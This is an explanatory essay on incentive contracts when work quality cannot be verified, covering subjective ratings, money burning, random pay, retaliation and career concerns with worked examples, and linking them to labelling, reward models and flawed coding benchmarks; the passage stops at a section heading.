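# Incentives and evaluation of workers and AI agents when outcomes cannot be verified

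## What it means for an outcome to be unverifiable, and who rates whom

In the economics of contracts, an outcome is verifiable if an outside party, usually a court, can establish what it was. Much work has no such outcome, so whoever pays for it has to rely on someone's opinion of how good it was. For example, an editor might commission an essay on the history of a canal for £400 and promise £100 more if the essay is good. Two readers judge it. One finds the argument fresh and gives it eight out of ten; the other finds it glib and gives it five. They reread it, trade reasons and still disagree, and a third reader would only add another opinion. Anyone can check the word count and the dates, but nothing can establish which rating is right. Magazine sales don't help, because they also depend on the cover and the rest of the issue.

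Economists call the editor the principal, who wants the work done and sets the pay, and the writer the agent, who does it. Each reader is a rater, and the principal can also rate the work herself. Effort is whatever the agent puts into the work that is a burden to him, here the days in the archive and the third draft, and the editor sees little of it. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) defines a contract as an agreement that its parties intend someone to enforce, either outsiders such as courts (external enforcement) or the parties themselves, because keeping to it suits them (self-enforcement). By this definition, the editor's promise of £100 for a good essay is a contract, even though no judge would know how to enforce it.

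Moral hazard arises when an agent chooses how much effort to make and the principal cannot see that effort. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (Ellingsen, Persson and Persson, 2016) introduces the problem through insurance: a fully insured driver may grow careless, and the insurer cannot tell carelessness from bad luck. Similarly, a fixed salary protects an employee from bad luck but gives him no financial reason to work harder. Tying pay to results gives him that reason but exposes him to luck. This trade-off assumes that there is a result to which pay can be tied.

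### Who learns the outcome

"Unverifiable" covers several situations that call for different contracts. The simplest way to separate them is by who learns how the work turned out.

If the editor pays by the word, or deducts £50 for late delivery, a court can establish the facts and enforce the bargain. The contract can then use any formula based only on facts the court can verify. It should often include facts the agent does not control. Ellingsen and colleagues give the example of a manager whose pay depends on her firm's share price. A rising market lifts share prices generally, so it is better to base her pay on how the firm's share price compares with those of similar firms.

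Sometimes both parties know how well the work was done but neither could prove it to an outsider, as when an editor and a writer both recognise a lazy essay. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, argue that much employment is like this, because an employee's contribution to the firm is too complex and subtle for a third party to verify, though a supervisor can assess it. Their example is Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment. The company paid piece rates for output, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on management's view of his cooperation, innovation and dependability. No court could enforce that bonus, but the firm has a reputation to protect, because workers who see it cheat will stop cooperating. The contract therefore works only if the firm expects to deal again with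 the same worker, or with others who hear what happened. If it does, the contract can be simple. Levin (2000), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, found that when both parties observe performance, they can use the same incentive scheme in every period and no other arrangement does better.

Reputation constrains people less when each party has only a private impression, because a writer who gets no bonus cannot tell whether the editor lied or honestly disliked the essay. Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman (2024), in *Robust Relational Contracts with Subjective Performance Evaluation*, explain that the agent's pay has to depend on what the principal saw, yet the principal has to do equally well whichever report she makes, or she would save money by reporting poor work. Both conditions can hold only if a bad report makes the agent lose something that the principal does not gain. The usual contracts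 achieve this by ending a profitable relationship with some probability whenever the principal withholds the bonus, or by sending the money to a third party. Lang (2023), in *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations*, adds random pay. An agent who dislikes risk more than the principal does is worse off with a gamble that costs the principal no more than a sure wage would. In one of Lang's contracts, the agent gets a high wage after every evaluation except the worst, which brings a lower wage with some chance of a bonus.

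In the model of Bhaskar and colleagues, the employer sees the output. In Sebald and Walzl's (2012) *Optimal contracts based on subjective evaluations and reciprocity*, neither side ever observes whether the project succeeded, and each receives only an imperfect, private signal of it. The canal essay is a case of the same kind. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives other examples. A policy expert predicts the effect of a decision that the government then does not take. A forecaster is asked about a date by which everyone concerned will have died. An adviser estimates the risk that a firm will go bankrupt, and if it does, the outcome is known but nobody is left to pay the adviser.

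If nobody learns the outcome, no contract, even a tacit one, can depend on it. The principal can pay a flat fee and hope the reports are honest, or pay for each report according to how it compares with other people's reports, which is called peer prediction. Lehmann advises against peer prediction wherever a direct check is possible, because it turns honest reporting into a game among the respondents, who may collude.

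### Verifiability by degrees

These situations differ by degree. Watson describes what a court can see by sorting all possible outcomes into groups. The court can tell which group an outcome falls in but cannot distinguish between outcomes in the same group, so pay must be the same for all of them. Better evidence makes the groups finer, which can only help the parties.

He illustrates the set-up with a worker who can put his effort into one of three projects, or do nothing. The manager sees the worker's choice. A court sees only a yes-or-no signal, which comes up "yes" with a different probability for each project and never if the worker is idle.

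| Project | Worker's cost | Manager's revenue | Joint gain | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 19 | 8 | 1/2 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1/4 |
| C | 22 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

Suppose the contract pays a bonus *b* whenever the signal is "yes". The worker can expect *b*/2 − 11 from project A, *b*/4 − 1 from B and *b* − 22 from C. He stays idle if *b* is below 4, picks B if it is between 4 and 28, and picks C above that. He would prefer A to B only if *b* were above 40, and A to C only if it were below 22, so no bonus makes him choose A, the best project. Court-enforced pay yields a joint gain of 0 with no verifiable signal, 6 with the signal, and 8 if the court could see which project he chose.

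Occasional checks can also encourage honesty. Lehmann notes that if an expert predicts which of ten studies will replicate and the principal can rerun only one, the right scoring formula still makes the honest answer the best one, at least for an expert who cares only about average earnings. The incentive to be honest shrinks as a check becomes less likely, unless the prize grows to match.

Computer code can be run and tested, but the results are unreliable if the tests or the task description are flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. An AI system reads the description and changes the code, and it passes if the new code passes a set of tests that the system has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138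 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The audit found material flaws in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of the 138 problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required an implementation detail that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests tries to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. For example, one problem came from a code change that fixed three faults, but the description mentions only one of them and the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous defects. These problems remained even though OpenAI had built the collection in 2024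 to eliminate such faults and three experts had reviewed every candidate problem.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model tended to fail them. Unfair tests would be concentrated among such problems. The audit found 82 problems with unfair tests, which is at least 16% or so of the benchmark's 500, since nobody audited the other 362. An audit of failures is also poorly suited to finding the opposite fault, tests so lax that they pass wrong code.

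OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers both faults in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark the company had recommended as a replacement. A review by AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of its 731 tasks broken, and a panel of engineers judged 34.1% broken. They differed most over lax tests, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of tasks and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Running a test establishes whether a program passes it, but whether the test was fair was partly a matter of opinion.

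A principal can still use a flawed measure, and Baker and colleagues work out how much weight to give it in a simple case. Effort raises the chance of a valuable result by a fixed amount, and raises the chance of a good score on the measure by *μ* times that amount. The multiplier *μ* averages 1 but varies from day to day, and the worker knows its value before he starts. If a valuable result is worth 1 to the firm, the best bonus for a good score is 1/(1 + the variance of *μ*). The best bonus is therefore 1 when the measure is perfectly faithful, but if *μ* is 0.5 on half the days and 1.5 on the others, the variance is 0.25 and the best bonus falls to 0.8. If a firm ignores this variation when it sets the bonus, workers put effort in the wrong places. Sears, for example, paid its car mechanics on the profits from repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics talked customers into repairs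 they did not need. Many firms respond to this problem by adding someone's judgement to the measure.

### Three rating chains

The rater is often neither the principal nor the agent, in which case the chain has at least three parties. The table shows three such chains, one from ordinary employment and two from building AI systems.

| Chain | Who pays | Who rates | What the rated party gains | What nobody can check |
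|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, supervisor, employee | The firm | The supervisor | A bonus or a raise | How much the employee added to the firm's value |
| AI company, data contractor, labeller | The AI company pays the contractor, which pays the labeller | The contractor | Pay, sometimes with a bonus | Whether the labeller weighed a judgement with care |
| Developer, human or AI judge, AI system | The developer pays for the judging; nobody pays the AI system | A labeller or a judging model | Reward, a number that training uses to make similar outputs more likely | How good an answer is where no test exists |

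A supervisor spends the firm's money rather than her own, so she is less tempted to under-rate work and may be lenient, meaning she rates it above her own best estimate.

A labeller is a person who produces or judges data for training AI systems. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this work as a moral hazard problem between a company and a labeller, leaving out the contractor. The labeller chooses how carefully to work, but careful work takes more effort and the company cannot see how careful the labeller is. When a labeller judges which of two answers is better, there is typically no true label to check the judgment against, because careful people may legitimately disagree. The finished AI system's performance also reveals little about any one labeller, because it is known only later and reflects the work of many.

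In the chain that ends with an AI system, "gains" is meant only in its technical sense. Both models and people judge AI systems, at least for evaluation. OpenAI had a judging model label how much each AI system in its audit revealed about problems it had seen in training, and in GDPval, another OpenAI evaluation, trained reviewers grade whole solutions. The labeller is rated in one chain and rates in another, so any carelessness that a contractor fails to notice affects the AI system's reward.

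A language model produces two answers to the same request, and a rater chooses the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to score answers and so predict which of two a rater would prefer. In the usual version, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first answer is exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two scores. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 give 73%, as do scores of 12 and 11. A score therefore ranks an answer against others but does not measure its quality on an absolute scale. The developer then trains the language model further, by trial and error, toward answers that the reward model scores highly. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model from the recorded choices without a separate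 reward model.

Both methods use the choices as given. Liu and colleagues model a careless labeller as one who flips a coin on some of the pairs. If 70% of people would prefer the first answer and the labeller pays attention only half the time, he picks it 60% of the time. No single choice shows that he was careless, since even careful labellers would choose the other answer 30% of the time.

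## When the payer's own rating can be believed

Suppose the editor commissions a short book review and promises the writer £10 on top of his fee if she finds it good. Careful work takes time and effort that he values at £3. It raises the chance that she privately thinks the review is good from 40% to 80%, and makes the review worth £8 more to her on average, so careful work would leave them £5 better off in total. But once she has the review, she must pay the £10 only if she calls it good, so she will always call it poor, whatever she thinks of it. The writer foresees this, expects no bonus and does careless work.

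Promising a larger bonus doesn't help, because a payer who owes a bonus of *b* gains exactly *b* by lying. Baker and colleagues add that a firm that expects no effort has no reason to pay a salary either, so in a one-off dealing the job may never exist. Economists have looked for ways to make a poor rating cost the payer as much as a good one, or to have someone else do the rating or the paying.

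### Sending the bonus elsewhere

The editor could commit herself to paying out £10 whatever she thinks of the review. The money goes to the writer if she reports "good" and to a charity if she reports "poor", so lying saves her nothing. Careful work raises the writer's expected bonus from £4 to £8, and this £4 gain exceeds the £3 that the work costs him. *Optimal contracting with subjective evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) built this kind of payment to outsiders into the standard principal-agent model.

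Even a careful writer gets a poor rating one time in five, so the editor and writer lose an average of £2 per review to a third party. A bonus of £7.50 would be just enough to make care worthwhile, since 40% of £7.50 is £3, and it would reduce the average loss to £1.50. If a court could verify the rating, the editor would keep the money after a poor review and the pair would lose nothing. Economists call the loss "money burning", even when the money goes to charity.

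Under this scheme, the editor gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth, and the model assumes that she reports honestly when she is indifferent. In practice, a slight grudge against the writer or a fondness for the charity could lead her to lie, and she has no incentive to read the review closely.

The parties may also undo the arrangement. After a poor report, both would rather split the £10 than give it away. If they expect to split it equally, a poor report costs the editor £5 and a good one £10, so she is again tempted to lie, and the writer has only £5 at stake. Payments of this kind are also hard to find in real employment. In the 2022 version of his paper, Lang quotes two pairs of economists who doubt that firms make them, and he notes that many theorists treat money burning as a metaphor for conflict. A worker who sulks, complains or works to rule after a bad rating harms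 the employer without gaining what the employer loses, so retaliation can make a rating credible much as these payments do.

With several agents, the money can stay within the firm. The editor could commission two reviews and promise £10 to the writer of the better one. She pays £10 whoever wins, so she has no financial reason to misreport. But the prize depends only on the comparison, so one writer wins it even if both reviews are bad, and two writers who know each other could agree to put in little effort and split the money.

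### Why pay hardly varies with the rating

In this example, the editor can distinguish three grades of work, poor, fair and good. The chances of these grades are 10%, 30% and 60% for careful work, and 40%, 40% and 20% for careless work. Care still costs the writer £3. The table compares three ways of dividing a fixed sum between the writer and the charity. In each case, the sum is just large enough to make care worthwhile for the writer.

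| Scheme | Writer's bonus if poor | If fair | If good | Average sum burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only good work | £0 | £0 | £7.50 | £3.00 |
| Sliding scale | £0 | £4.29 | £8.57 | £2.14 |
| Withhold only for poor work | £0 | £10 | £10 | £1.00 |

The last scheme wastes the least. A careless writer is four times as likely as a careful one to get "poor" but only a third more likely to get "fair", so taking money away after a "fair" rating mostly penalizes writers who did try. The editor's total payout is largest under this scheme, but she can lower the basic fee to match, because a careful writer nearly always collects the bonus.

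This arithmetic explains MacLeod's finding that optimal pay is more compressed than it would be with a verifiable measure. If a court could verify the grades, no scheme would burn anything, and the best contract for a writer who dislikes risk would generally pay a different amount for each grade. When only the editor knows the grade, she has no reason to pay differently for fair and good work. Ratings can therefore bunch at the top even when the rater is unbiased and sees fine differences, because she has a good reason not to pay for them.

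MacLeod also warned that studies understate discrimination when they compare the pay of workers with equal performance. An employee who expects unfair ratings has less to gain from effort, so his performance falls along with his pay. Such studies then attribute part of the pay gap to worse work rather than to discrimination.

The calculation so far leaves out the writer's opinion of his review. Suppose he and the editor always form the same impression, though neither could prove it. The contract could then send the £10 to charity only if the editor reports "poor" and the writer says the review was good. If they agree that it was poor, she keeps the money. After a good review, lying saves her nothing, because the writer will contradict her. He has no reason to exaggerate, since his pay depends only on what she reports. If both are honest, they always agree and no money goes to charity.

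In reality, the principal's and agent's impressions agree only partly, and honest disagreements cost money. MacLeod's optimal contract, as restated in *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022), also bases the agent's pay on the principal's report alone. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited* (Chen, Chen and Ho, 2016) found that with correlated impressions this remains optimal if the agent is risk-averse and the principal's information is more precise than the agent's. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod and Tan, 2016) studied contracts in which an expert agent's own information affects his pay, as with physicians and financial advisers. Such an agent may shade his reports too, and the paper found these contracts much more complex to design.

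### The value of future dealings

An editor who needs more reviews has another reason to pay. Let δ be the value today of £1 that arrives with the next review, so that £1 arriving two reviews ahead is worth δ². Suppose the writer can judge his work as well as the editor can. If she cheats him once, he never trusts her again and hands in only careless work. She then loses *S*, her gain from careful work, at every later review. Cheating saves her *b* now and costs her

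δ*S* + δ²*S* + δ³*S* + … = δ*S*/(1 − δ).

She keeps her promise only if *b* is no larger than δ/(1 − δ) times *S*. In the example, *S* is £5 if she can set the fee low enough to keep the whole gain. With δ = 0.9, the multiplier is 9, so she can credibly promise up to £45. With δ = 0.5, the multiplier is 1, so the largest credible bonus is £5. The writer needs at least £7.50 to take care, so he does careless work, although both would gain from careful work. She can credibly promise £7.50 only if δ is at least 0.6.

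Baker and colleagues write the same condition with an interest rate per period, *r*, as *S* ≥ *rb*. In their numerical example, a worker chooses the probability *a* of producing something worth 1, at a personal cost of 3*a*², and could earn 0.02 elsewhere. A bonus of *b* leads him to choose *a* = *b*/6. After the firm has paid him enough to stay, its profit per period is *b*/6 − *b*²/12 − 0.02, which peaks at 0.063 with a bonus of 1. At an interest rate of 5%, the firm needs a profit of 0.05 to make that bonus credible. At 7% it would need 0.07, so the largest credible bonus is about 0.89. At 10% no bonus is credible.

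The interest rate here also reflects the chance that the relationship ends. If the firm discounts the future at 2% and there is a 5% chance that each period is the last, it behaves as if *r* were about 7.4%. A better outside job for the worker has a similar effect, because the firm must pay more to keep him and has less to lose by cheating. At an interest rate of 6%, raising his outside wage from 0.02 to 0.03 cuts the best bonus from 1 to about 0.86.

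A verifiable but flawed measure of performance can either support the promise or undermine it. The measure's distortion is the variance of *μ*, the daily variation in how strongly effort affects the score. In the same case at an interest rate of 8%, the best subjective bonus is 0.69 with no usable measure. As a very poor measure improves, the relationship becomes more valuable and the credible bonus rises to 0.74. Once the variance falls below about 3.2, however, the firm could make a profit by paying on the measure alone. It then loses less by cheating, so the credible bonus shrinks, reaching zero at a variance of about 0.92. Over that range the firm's profit falls from 0.059 to 0.023, because it loses its ability to make a believable promise even as the measure improves.

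All this assumes that the worker can tell when the firm has cheated him. If he can't, trust must sometimes break down even after an honest poor rating. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the relationship ends with some probability whenever the editor withholds the £10 bonus. Allowing for those breakdowns, the relationship is worth £27 to her from the next review onward, so a 37% chance of losing it offsets the £10 she would save by not paying. Honest poor ratings then destroy an average of £2 of value per review, the same amount the charity received. As Lang observes of Levin's repeated model, conflict replaces burned money, and the value of continuing the relationship limits how much conflict can destroy.

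### Holding back the verdict

The editor can waste less money by delaying her rating. Suppose she commissions two reviews and gives no opinion until she has read both. She then reports only whether both were poor. If they were, £37.50 goes to charity. Otherwise, the writer gets it.

A writer who takes care over both reviews has a 20% × 20% = 4% chance of losing the £37.50, an average loss of £1.50. If he is careless with one, the chance rises to 12%. The extra 8% chance of losing £37.50 adds £3 to his average loss, exactly what taking care over that review costs him. Rating each review separately would burn an average of £3 across the pair, so withholding the ratings until both reviews are done halves the waste. This works because the writer doesn't know the first rating when he writes the second review. If he knew it was good, the £37.50 would be safe and he would have no reason to take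 care over the second.

The average total loss stays at £1.50 with more reviews. Fuchs (2005), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, showed that in the best contract of fixed length the parties destroy resources only after the worst possible run of results, and that the amount doesn't depend on the number of periods or on how much the parties discount the future. The sum at stake does grow in the example. Three reviews need £187.50 and five need nearly £4,700, all of which goes to the charity if every review is poor.

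Fuchs found that when the relationship has no fixed end, the principal can do as well as possible by paying a constant wage above what the agent could earn elsewhere and giving no feedback until she fires him. The 2007 published version adds that longer intervals between reviews are preferable but harder to implement, and that such contracts come close to the ideal if both parties are very patient. *A Foundation for Efficiency Wage Contracts* (2018) reaches a similar arrangement under a different restriction on how the parties behave. In this arrangement, reports are pass or fail, each covers only the work since the previous report, and the threat of dismissal provides all the incentive.

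Keeping ratings from the agent works less well if he has a fair idea of how his work turned out. A writer who is sure that his first review was good will relax over the second, even if the editor tells him nothing. Chan and Zheng (2009) let both parties form private impressions over several periods. They found that the principal should punish poor work even after a good start, and should let the agent make up for a bad start. Of two agents with the same number of good ratings, the one who improved should therefore earn more than the one who declined. The loss rises with the correlation between the two parties' impressions, and falls to the level Fuchs found as the correlation disappears.

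These models also leave out the harm to learning, since a writer who hears nothing for five reviews cannot correct a fault in the first. A firm that uses ratings to teach as well as to pay would have to weigh the saving against that loss.

### Paying with a gamble

Lang's random pay makes the charity unnecessary. It relies on the agent disliking risk more than the principal does. Earlier proofs that credible ratings require payments to outsiders assumed that each combination of reports leads to one fixed payment, so they don't apply to random pay.

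Suppose the writer's total pay is £100 after a good report, while after a poor one a coin toss decides whether he gets £40 or £160. The gamble also costs the editor £100 on average, so if she doesn't mind risk, she has no reason to lie. If the writer's satisfaction grows with the square root of his pay, he values the gamble at (½√40 + ½√160)² = £90. A poor rating therefore leaves him £10 worse off, as it did under the original promise, but all the money stays between the two of them because his loss comes from bearing risk.

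Lang proved that random contracts can always replace payments to third parties in this way, and that they are at least as efficient as contracts with fixed payments. How often the gamble takes place depends on what the agent and the principal know. If the agent has no useful view of his own work, the gamble follows the worst rating, and some honest agents face it. If he understands what the principal is looking for, the contract can reserve the gamble for cases in which her rating contradicts his own assessment. If she can observe his effort, the contract can reserve it for an agent who departs from the agreed effort. In the last two cases, the threat of the gamble is enough, and it never takes place. A firm therefore has a reason to explain its standards to employees even when the job has only one task.

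The gamble is also less vulnerable to renegotiation. Before the coin is tossed, both parties would accept a sure £95 instead, which would bring back the editor's temptation. After the toss, the winner will refuse to renegotiate, so Lang recommends settling the gamble as soon as the reports are in. As in the rest of this literature, he assumes that the parties don't renegotiate between the agent's work and its evaluation. Otherwise they would agree to remove the agent's risk as soon as he finished working.

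Lang suggests that this helps explain why firms give stock options to ordinary staff, who can barely affect the share price. The 2022 version cites a sample of 663 large American firms in which an average rank-and-file employee received options worth about $6,981 a year between 1996 and 2011. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Options may also help firms retain staff or save cash. Under Lang's theory, pay should be risky after a bad rating or a disagreement, and giving options to everyone, or more to the best performers, does not fit this pattern. Uncertain arbitration after a disputed rating fits it better.

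### A rater who does not pay

When a manager rates the worker and the firm pays him, a different conflict replaces the temptation to under-rate. Castro-Pires (2023), in *Agency in Hierarchies*, modelled a firm that employs a manager and a worker. Everyone sees the worker's output, such as a shop's sales, but the manager's impression of his effort is private. The firm chooses a rating scale and sets the pay of both for each combination of output and rating.

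In the model, the firm can do as well with two grades as with any other scale. If the manager's own pay depended on the rating she gave, she would choose whichever rating paid her most, so the firm has to pay her the same for every rating. She still gains from higher output, perhaps because it helps her career, so she wants the worker to try as hard as possible. Since the firm pays for the incentives, she makes them as strong as she can by using only the grades that pay the worker the most and the least.

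In the earlier example with three impressions, the grades might pay £0, £5 and £10. If the manager gives fair work the middle grade, care raises the worker's expected bonus by £3.50. If she gives it the lowest grade, care raises the bonus by £4, because a careless worker is more likely to produce fair work than a careful one. A fair impression therefore counts as bad when she has no other information, but sales can change how she grades it. The table shows her rule when high sales are twice as likely with care as without it, and low sales half as likely.

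| Manager's impression | Chance with care | Chance without care | Rating after high sales | Rating after low sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10% | 40% | Bad | Bad |
| Fair | 30% | 40% | Good | Bad |
| Good | 60% | 20% | Good | Good |

The manager gives the better rating whenever her impression and the sales together are more likely to come from care than from carelessness. This makes her look generous when sales are high and harsh when they are low, even if she has no bias toward the worker. If care made high sales five times as likely and low sales a fifth as likely, she would rate every worker good after high sales and bad after low sales. The rating would then only repeat the sales figures, so the firm should not pay for it.

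This division of the grades differs from the one that minimises burned money. The editor who had to give up £10 in any case wanted to pay for fair work in full, because withholding money from careful writers was wasteful. The manager cares only about effort, and treats fair work as bad unless sales were high. Both models predict coarse ratings, so finding bunched ratings in a firm's records isn't enough to tell which model applies. Castro-Pires cites a 2017 review by Frederiksen and colleagues, who found ratings concentrated on a few points of the scale, often two, in every firm whose records they examined. Managers who dislike giving bad news could produce the same pattern, but that is a different problem, because the manager here has no wish to spare the worker.

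A risk-averse worker has to be paid more to accept extreme incentives, so the firm would prefer less extreme ones. It may therefore gain by hiding some information from the manager. If this leads her to give more good ratings when sales are low and fewer when they are high, the worker's pay varies less and the firm can employ him for less.

A forced ranking, in which the firm fixes in advance how many workers may receive each grade, also restrains the manager, because she can no longer adjust the number of rewards to suit herself. Castro-Pires found that a ranking does better than individual ratings when her private information is noisy, but worse when she is well informed, because a ranking discards how well each person did.

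### Ratings that other employers pay for

A rating can also motivate an employee on a fixed salary if it affects promotion or offers from other employers. Economists call such incentives career concerns. The firm that rates him has no bonus to save by marking him down.

Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, asked how a principal should rate several agents to get the most effort from them. Each agent's output is the sum of his talent, his effort and luck. Nobody, including the agent, knows his talent in advance. The principal observes everyone's output and turns it into ratings using a rule she announces when she hires them. Employers know the rule and offer each agent a wage equal to his expected talent, given the rating they see. The model relies heavily on the principal keeping to the announced rule. Yildirim argues that personnel policies can hold a firm to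 such a rule, but the model does not cover a manager who reports a private impression and could change her mind afterwards.

Agents' talents may be correlated, for example because they came through the same training scheme. An employer who sees one agent do well will then think better of the whole group. This weakens incentives, because the more an employer learns about an agent from his colleagues, the less the agent's own output affects his wage.

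An example with two agents shows the size of the effect. Let each agent's talent have a variance of 1 and his luck a variance of 3, with a correlation of ½ between the two agents' talents and none between their luck. Let effort *a* cost *a*²/2, so that an agent works until *a* equals the amount by which one more unit of output raises his wage. His effort is 0.238 if employers see both outputs and 0.250 if they see only his own. The best rating raises it to 0.254 by giving his colleague's output about 12% of the weight of his own. Employers who saw both outputs would give the colleague's output 40% of the weight of his own. The gain is small with two agents, but it grows as the firm adds colleagues whose output is informative about the agent's talent.

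When talent and luck are normally distributed and the agents' luck is independent, the best rating credits an agent for his colleagues' success if luck varies more than talent, as in this example, and marks him down for it if talent varies more. Yildirim calls ratings of the first kind team-based. Shared luck, such as a good year for the whole trade, also favours marking down. In the example, the best rating starts to mark an agent down for his colleagues' success when the correlation between the agents' luck exceeds about 0.17.

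Adobe, Microsoft and General Electric abandoned relative rankings by the mid-2010s, while Google, Meta and Amazon have strengthened them since 2022. Yildirim and Castro-Pires give different reasons for comparing employees. In Castro-Pires's model, a ranking limits how generous a manager can be with the firm's money, and it is most useful when she knows little. In Yildirim's, a comparison changes what employers infer about talent, and it helps most when output is a precise sign of talent. A firm choosing between ranking and individual rating would have to know which of these problems it has.

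It would also have to decide who sees the ratings. So far, each agent's prospective employers have seen only his own rating. If they can see everyone's, they can use his colleagues' ratings to correct their estimate of him, and the principal can no longer tailor each rating to get the most effort. No agent works harder than under confidential ratings, and some may work less. Average wages are the same either way, because employers pay for expected talent and publishing ratings doesn't change average talent. The principal therefore prefers confidential ratings, and the agents prefer published ones.

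## How the threat of retaliation can keep a rater truthful

A writer who thinks the editor has cheated him might complain to the publisher, miss the next deadline or warn other writers against working with her. If this would harm her more than paying the bonus would, she will pay it when she likes his review, even with no charity or court to hold her to it.

*Optimal contracts based on subjective performance evaluations and reciprocity* (Sebald and Walzl, 2015) models this problem as hurt pride. An agent who thinks he did well retaliates when the principal tells him he did not. The idea came from a laboratory experiment by Sebald and Walzl, in which people punished raters who judged their work less favourably than they did themselves, even when their pay was fixed.

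In a contract that sends money to a charity, the parties choose how much the principal loses by giving a poor rating. With retaliation, her loss depends on the agent's temper and on how much harm he can do. It may be too small to keep her honest, or so large that she never dares to give a poor rating.

### The model

The editor again commissions a short review, which is worth φ to her if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Neither she nor the writer ever learns whether it succeeded. Only a capable writer can succeed, and neither of them knows whether this one is capable. If he is, his chance of success equals his effort *p*.

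If the review fails, both of them think it poor. If it succeeds, the editor may still miss its merits, and so may the writer. The example uses these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| κ | Chance that the writer is capable | 0.8 |
| *p* | Chance that a capable writer succeeds, set by his effort | 0.5 |
| *g* | Chance that the editor thinks a successful review good | 0.8 |
| ρ | Chance that the writer simply shares her impression | 0.5 |
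| *x* | Chance that he thinks a successful review good when he judges for himself | 0.6 |

The editor sets a fixed fee and promises the writer a bonus *b* if she reports that his review is good. The writer works, each of them forms an impression of the review, and she makes her report. He feels hurt only if he thinks the review is good and she reports that it is poor.

The hurt is as bad for him as losing *Y*. Retaliating at level *q*, between 0 and 1, relieves a share *q* of the hurt, but costs him *c*(*q*) and the editor *q*ψ. Suppose *Y* is £3 and *c*(*q*) is £2.25*q*². He retaliates up to *q* = 2/3, where a little more would cost him as much as it relieved. He is left with £1 of hurt and has spent £1 on retaliation, so the episode costs him £2 in all.

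### How large the bonus must be

Effort makes a bonus more likely, but it also makes a dispute more likely, because only a successful review can leave the writer proud and the editor unimpressed. The editor misses the merits of a successful review 20% of the time. In 30% of those cases, the writer judges the review for himself and thinks it is good. A dispute therefore follows 6% of successful reviews, a share given by (1 − *g*)(1 − ρ)*x*.

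Let effort cost the writer 2*p*² in pounds, so that at *p* = 0.5 the marginal cost of effort is 2. He will choose that effort only if the bonus covers both this cost and the added risk of a dispute:

*b* = [marginal cost of effort/κ + (1 − *g*)(1 − ρ)*x* × cost of a dispute to him]/*g*

= [2/0.8 + 0.06 × 2]/0.8 ≈ £3.28.

Bonuses under £0.15 produce no effort, because they don't make up for the risk of disputes that success would bring.

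### The largest and smallest credible bonus

Suppose the editor thinks the review is good. The review must then have succeeded, so the writer agrees with her with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)*x*, or 80%. Calling it poor saves her the bonus but brings retaliation 80% of the time. She tells the truth only if the bonus is no larger than

(ρ + (1 − ρ)*x*) × *q*ψ.

If retaliation costs her £3, the largest credible bonus is £2.40. That is less than the £3.28 needed, so the writer cuts his effort from 0.5 to 0.36.

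Now suppose she thinks the review is poor. An honest report saves her the bonus, but the writer may disagree and retaliate, which she could avoid by paying him anyway. She tells the truth only if the bonus is at least as large as the retaliation she expects. To calculate the expected retaliation, she needs the probability that he thinks he did well, given that she thinks he did not.

Out of 1,000 commissions, 800 go to capable writers, and 400 of those succeed. The editor likes 320 of the successes and misses the other 80. She therefore thinks 680 reviews poor, including the 600 failures. Among the 80 successes she missed, the writer thinks well of his work in 24. The chance is 24/680, or about 3.5%. In symbols, Bayes' rule gives

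κ*p*(1 − *g*)(1 − ρ)*x*/(1 − κ*pg*),

and the smallest credible bonus is this chance times *q*ψ.

The 2014 working-paper version by Sebald and Walzl counts the editor's poor impression twice. It lowers κ from 80% to 71% to allow for the impression, then puts the 71% into a formula that already allows for it. The result is 3.0% instead of 3.5%. Correcting the error raises the smallest credible bonus but doesn't change the direction in which κ, *g*, ρ or *x* moves it.

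The table applies both limits to the £3.28 bonus.

| Cost of retaliation to the editor | Smallest credible bonus | Largest credible bonus | Can she promise £3.28? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3 | £0.11 | £2.40 | No, she would withhold it after good work |
| £10 | £0.35 | £8.00 | Yes |
| £150 | £5.29 | £120.00 | No, she would pay it after poor work |

In the last case the editor pays regardless of what she saw, because even a small chance of a £150 dispute worries her more than losing £3.28. The writer expects to be paid either way, so he or she makes no effort. The £3.28 promise is believable only if retaliation would cost the editor between about £4.10 and £93.

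Sebald and Walzl conclude that if an editor's preferred bonus is too small to be credible, she should raise it to the smallest credible level, provided she can still make a profit. They treat that level as fixed, but it rises with effort, because a writer who works harder is more likely to have succeeded without the editor noticing. In the £150 case, a bonus of £5.29 would bring so much effort that the smallest credible bonus would rise to about £12.50. The editor does better to promise a smaller bonus. Any bonus up to about £0.79 is credible, though even £0.79 brings an effort of only 0.10.

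### Why more conflict can leave both better off

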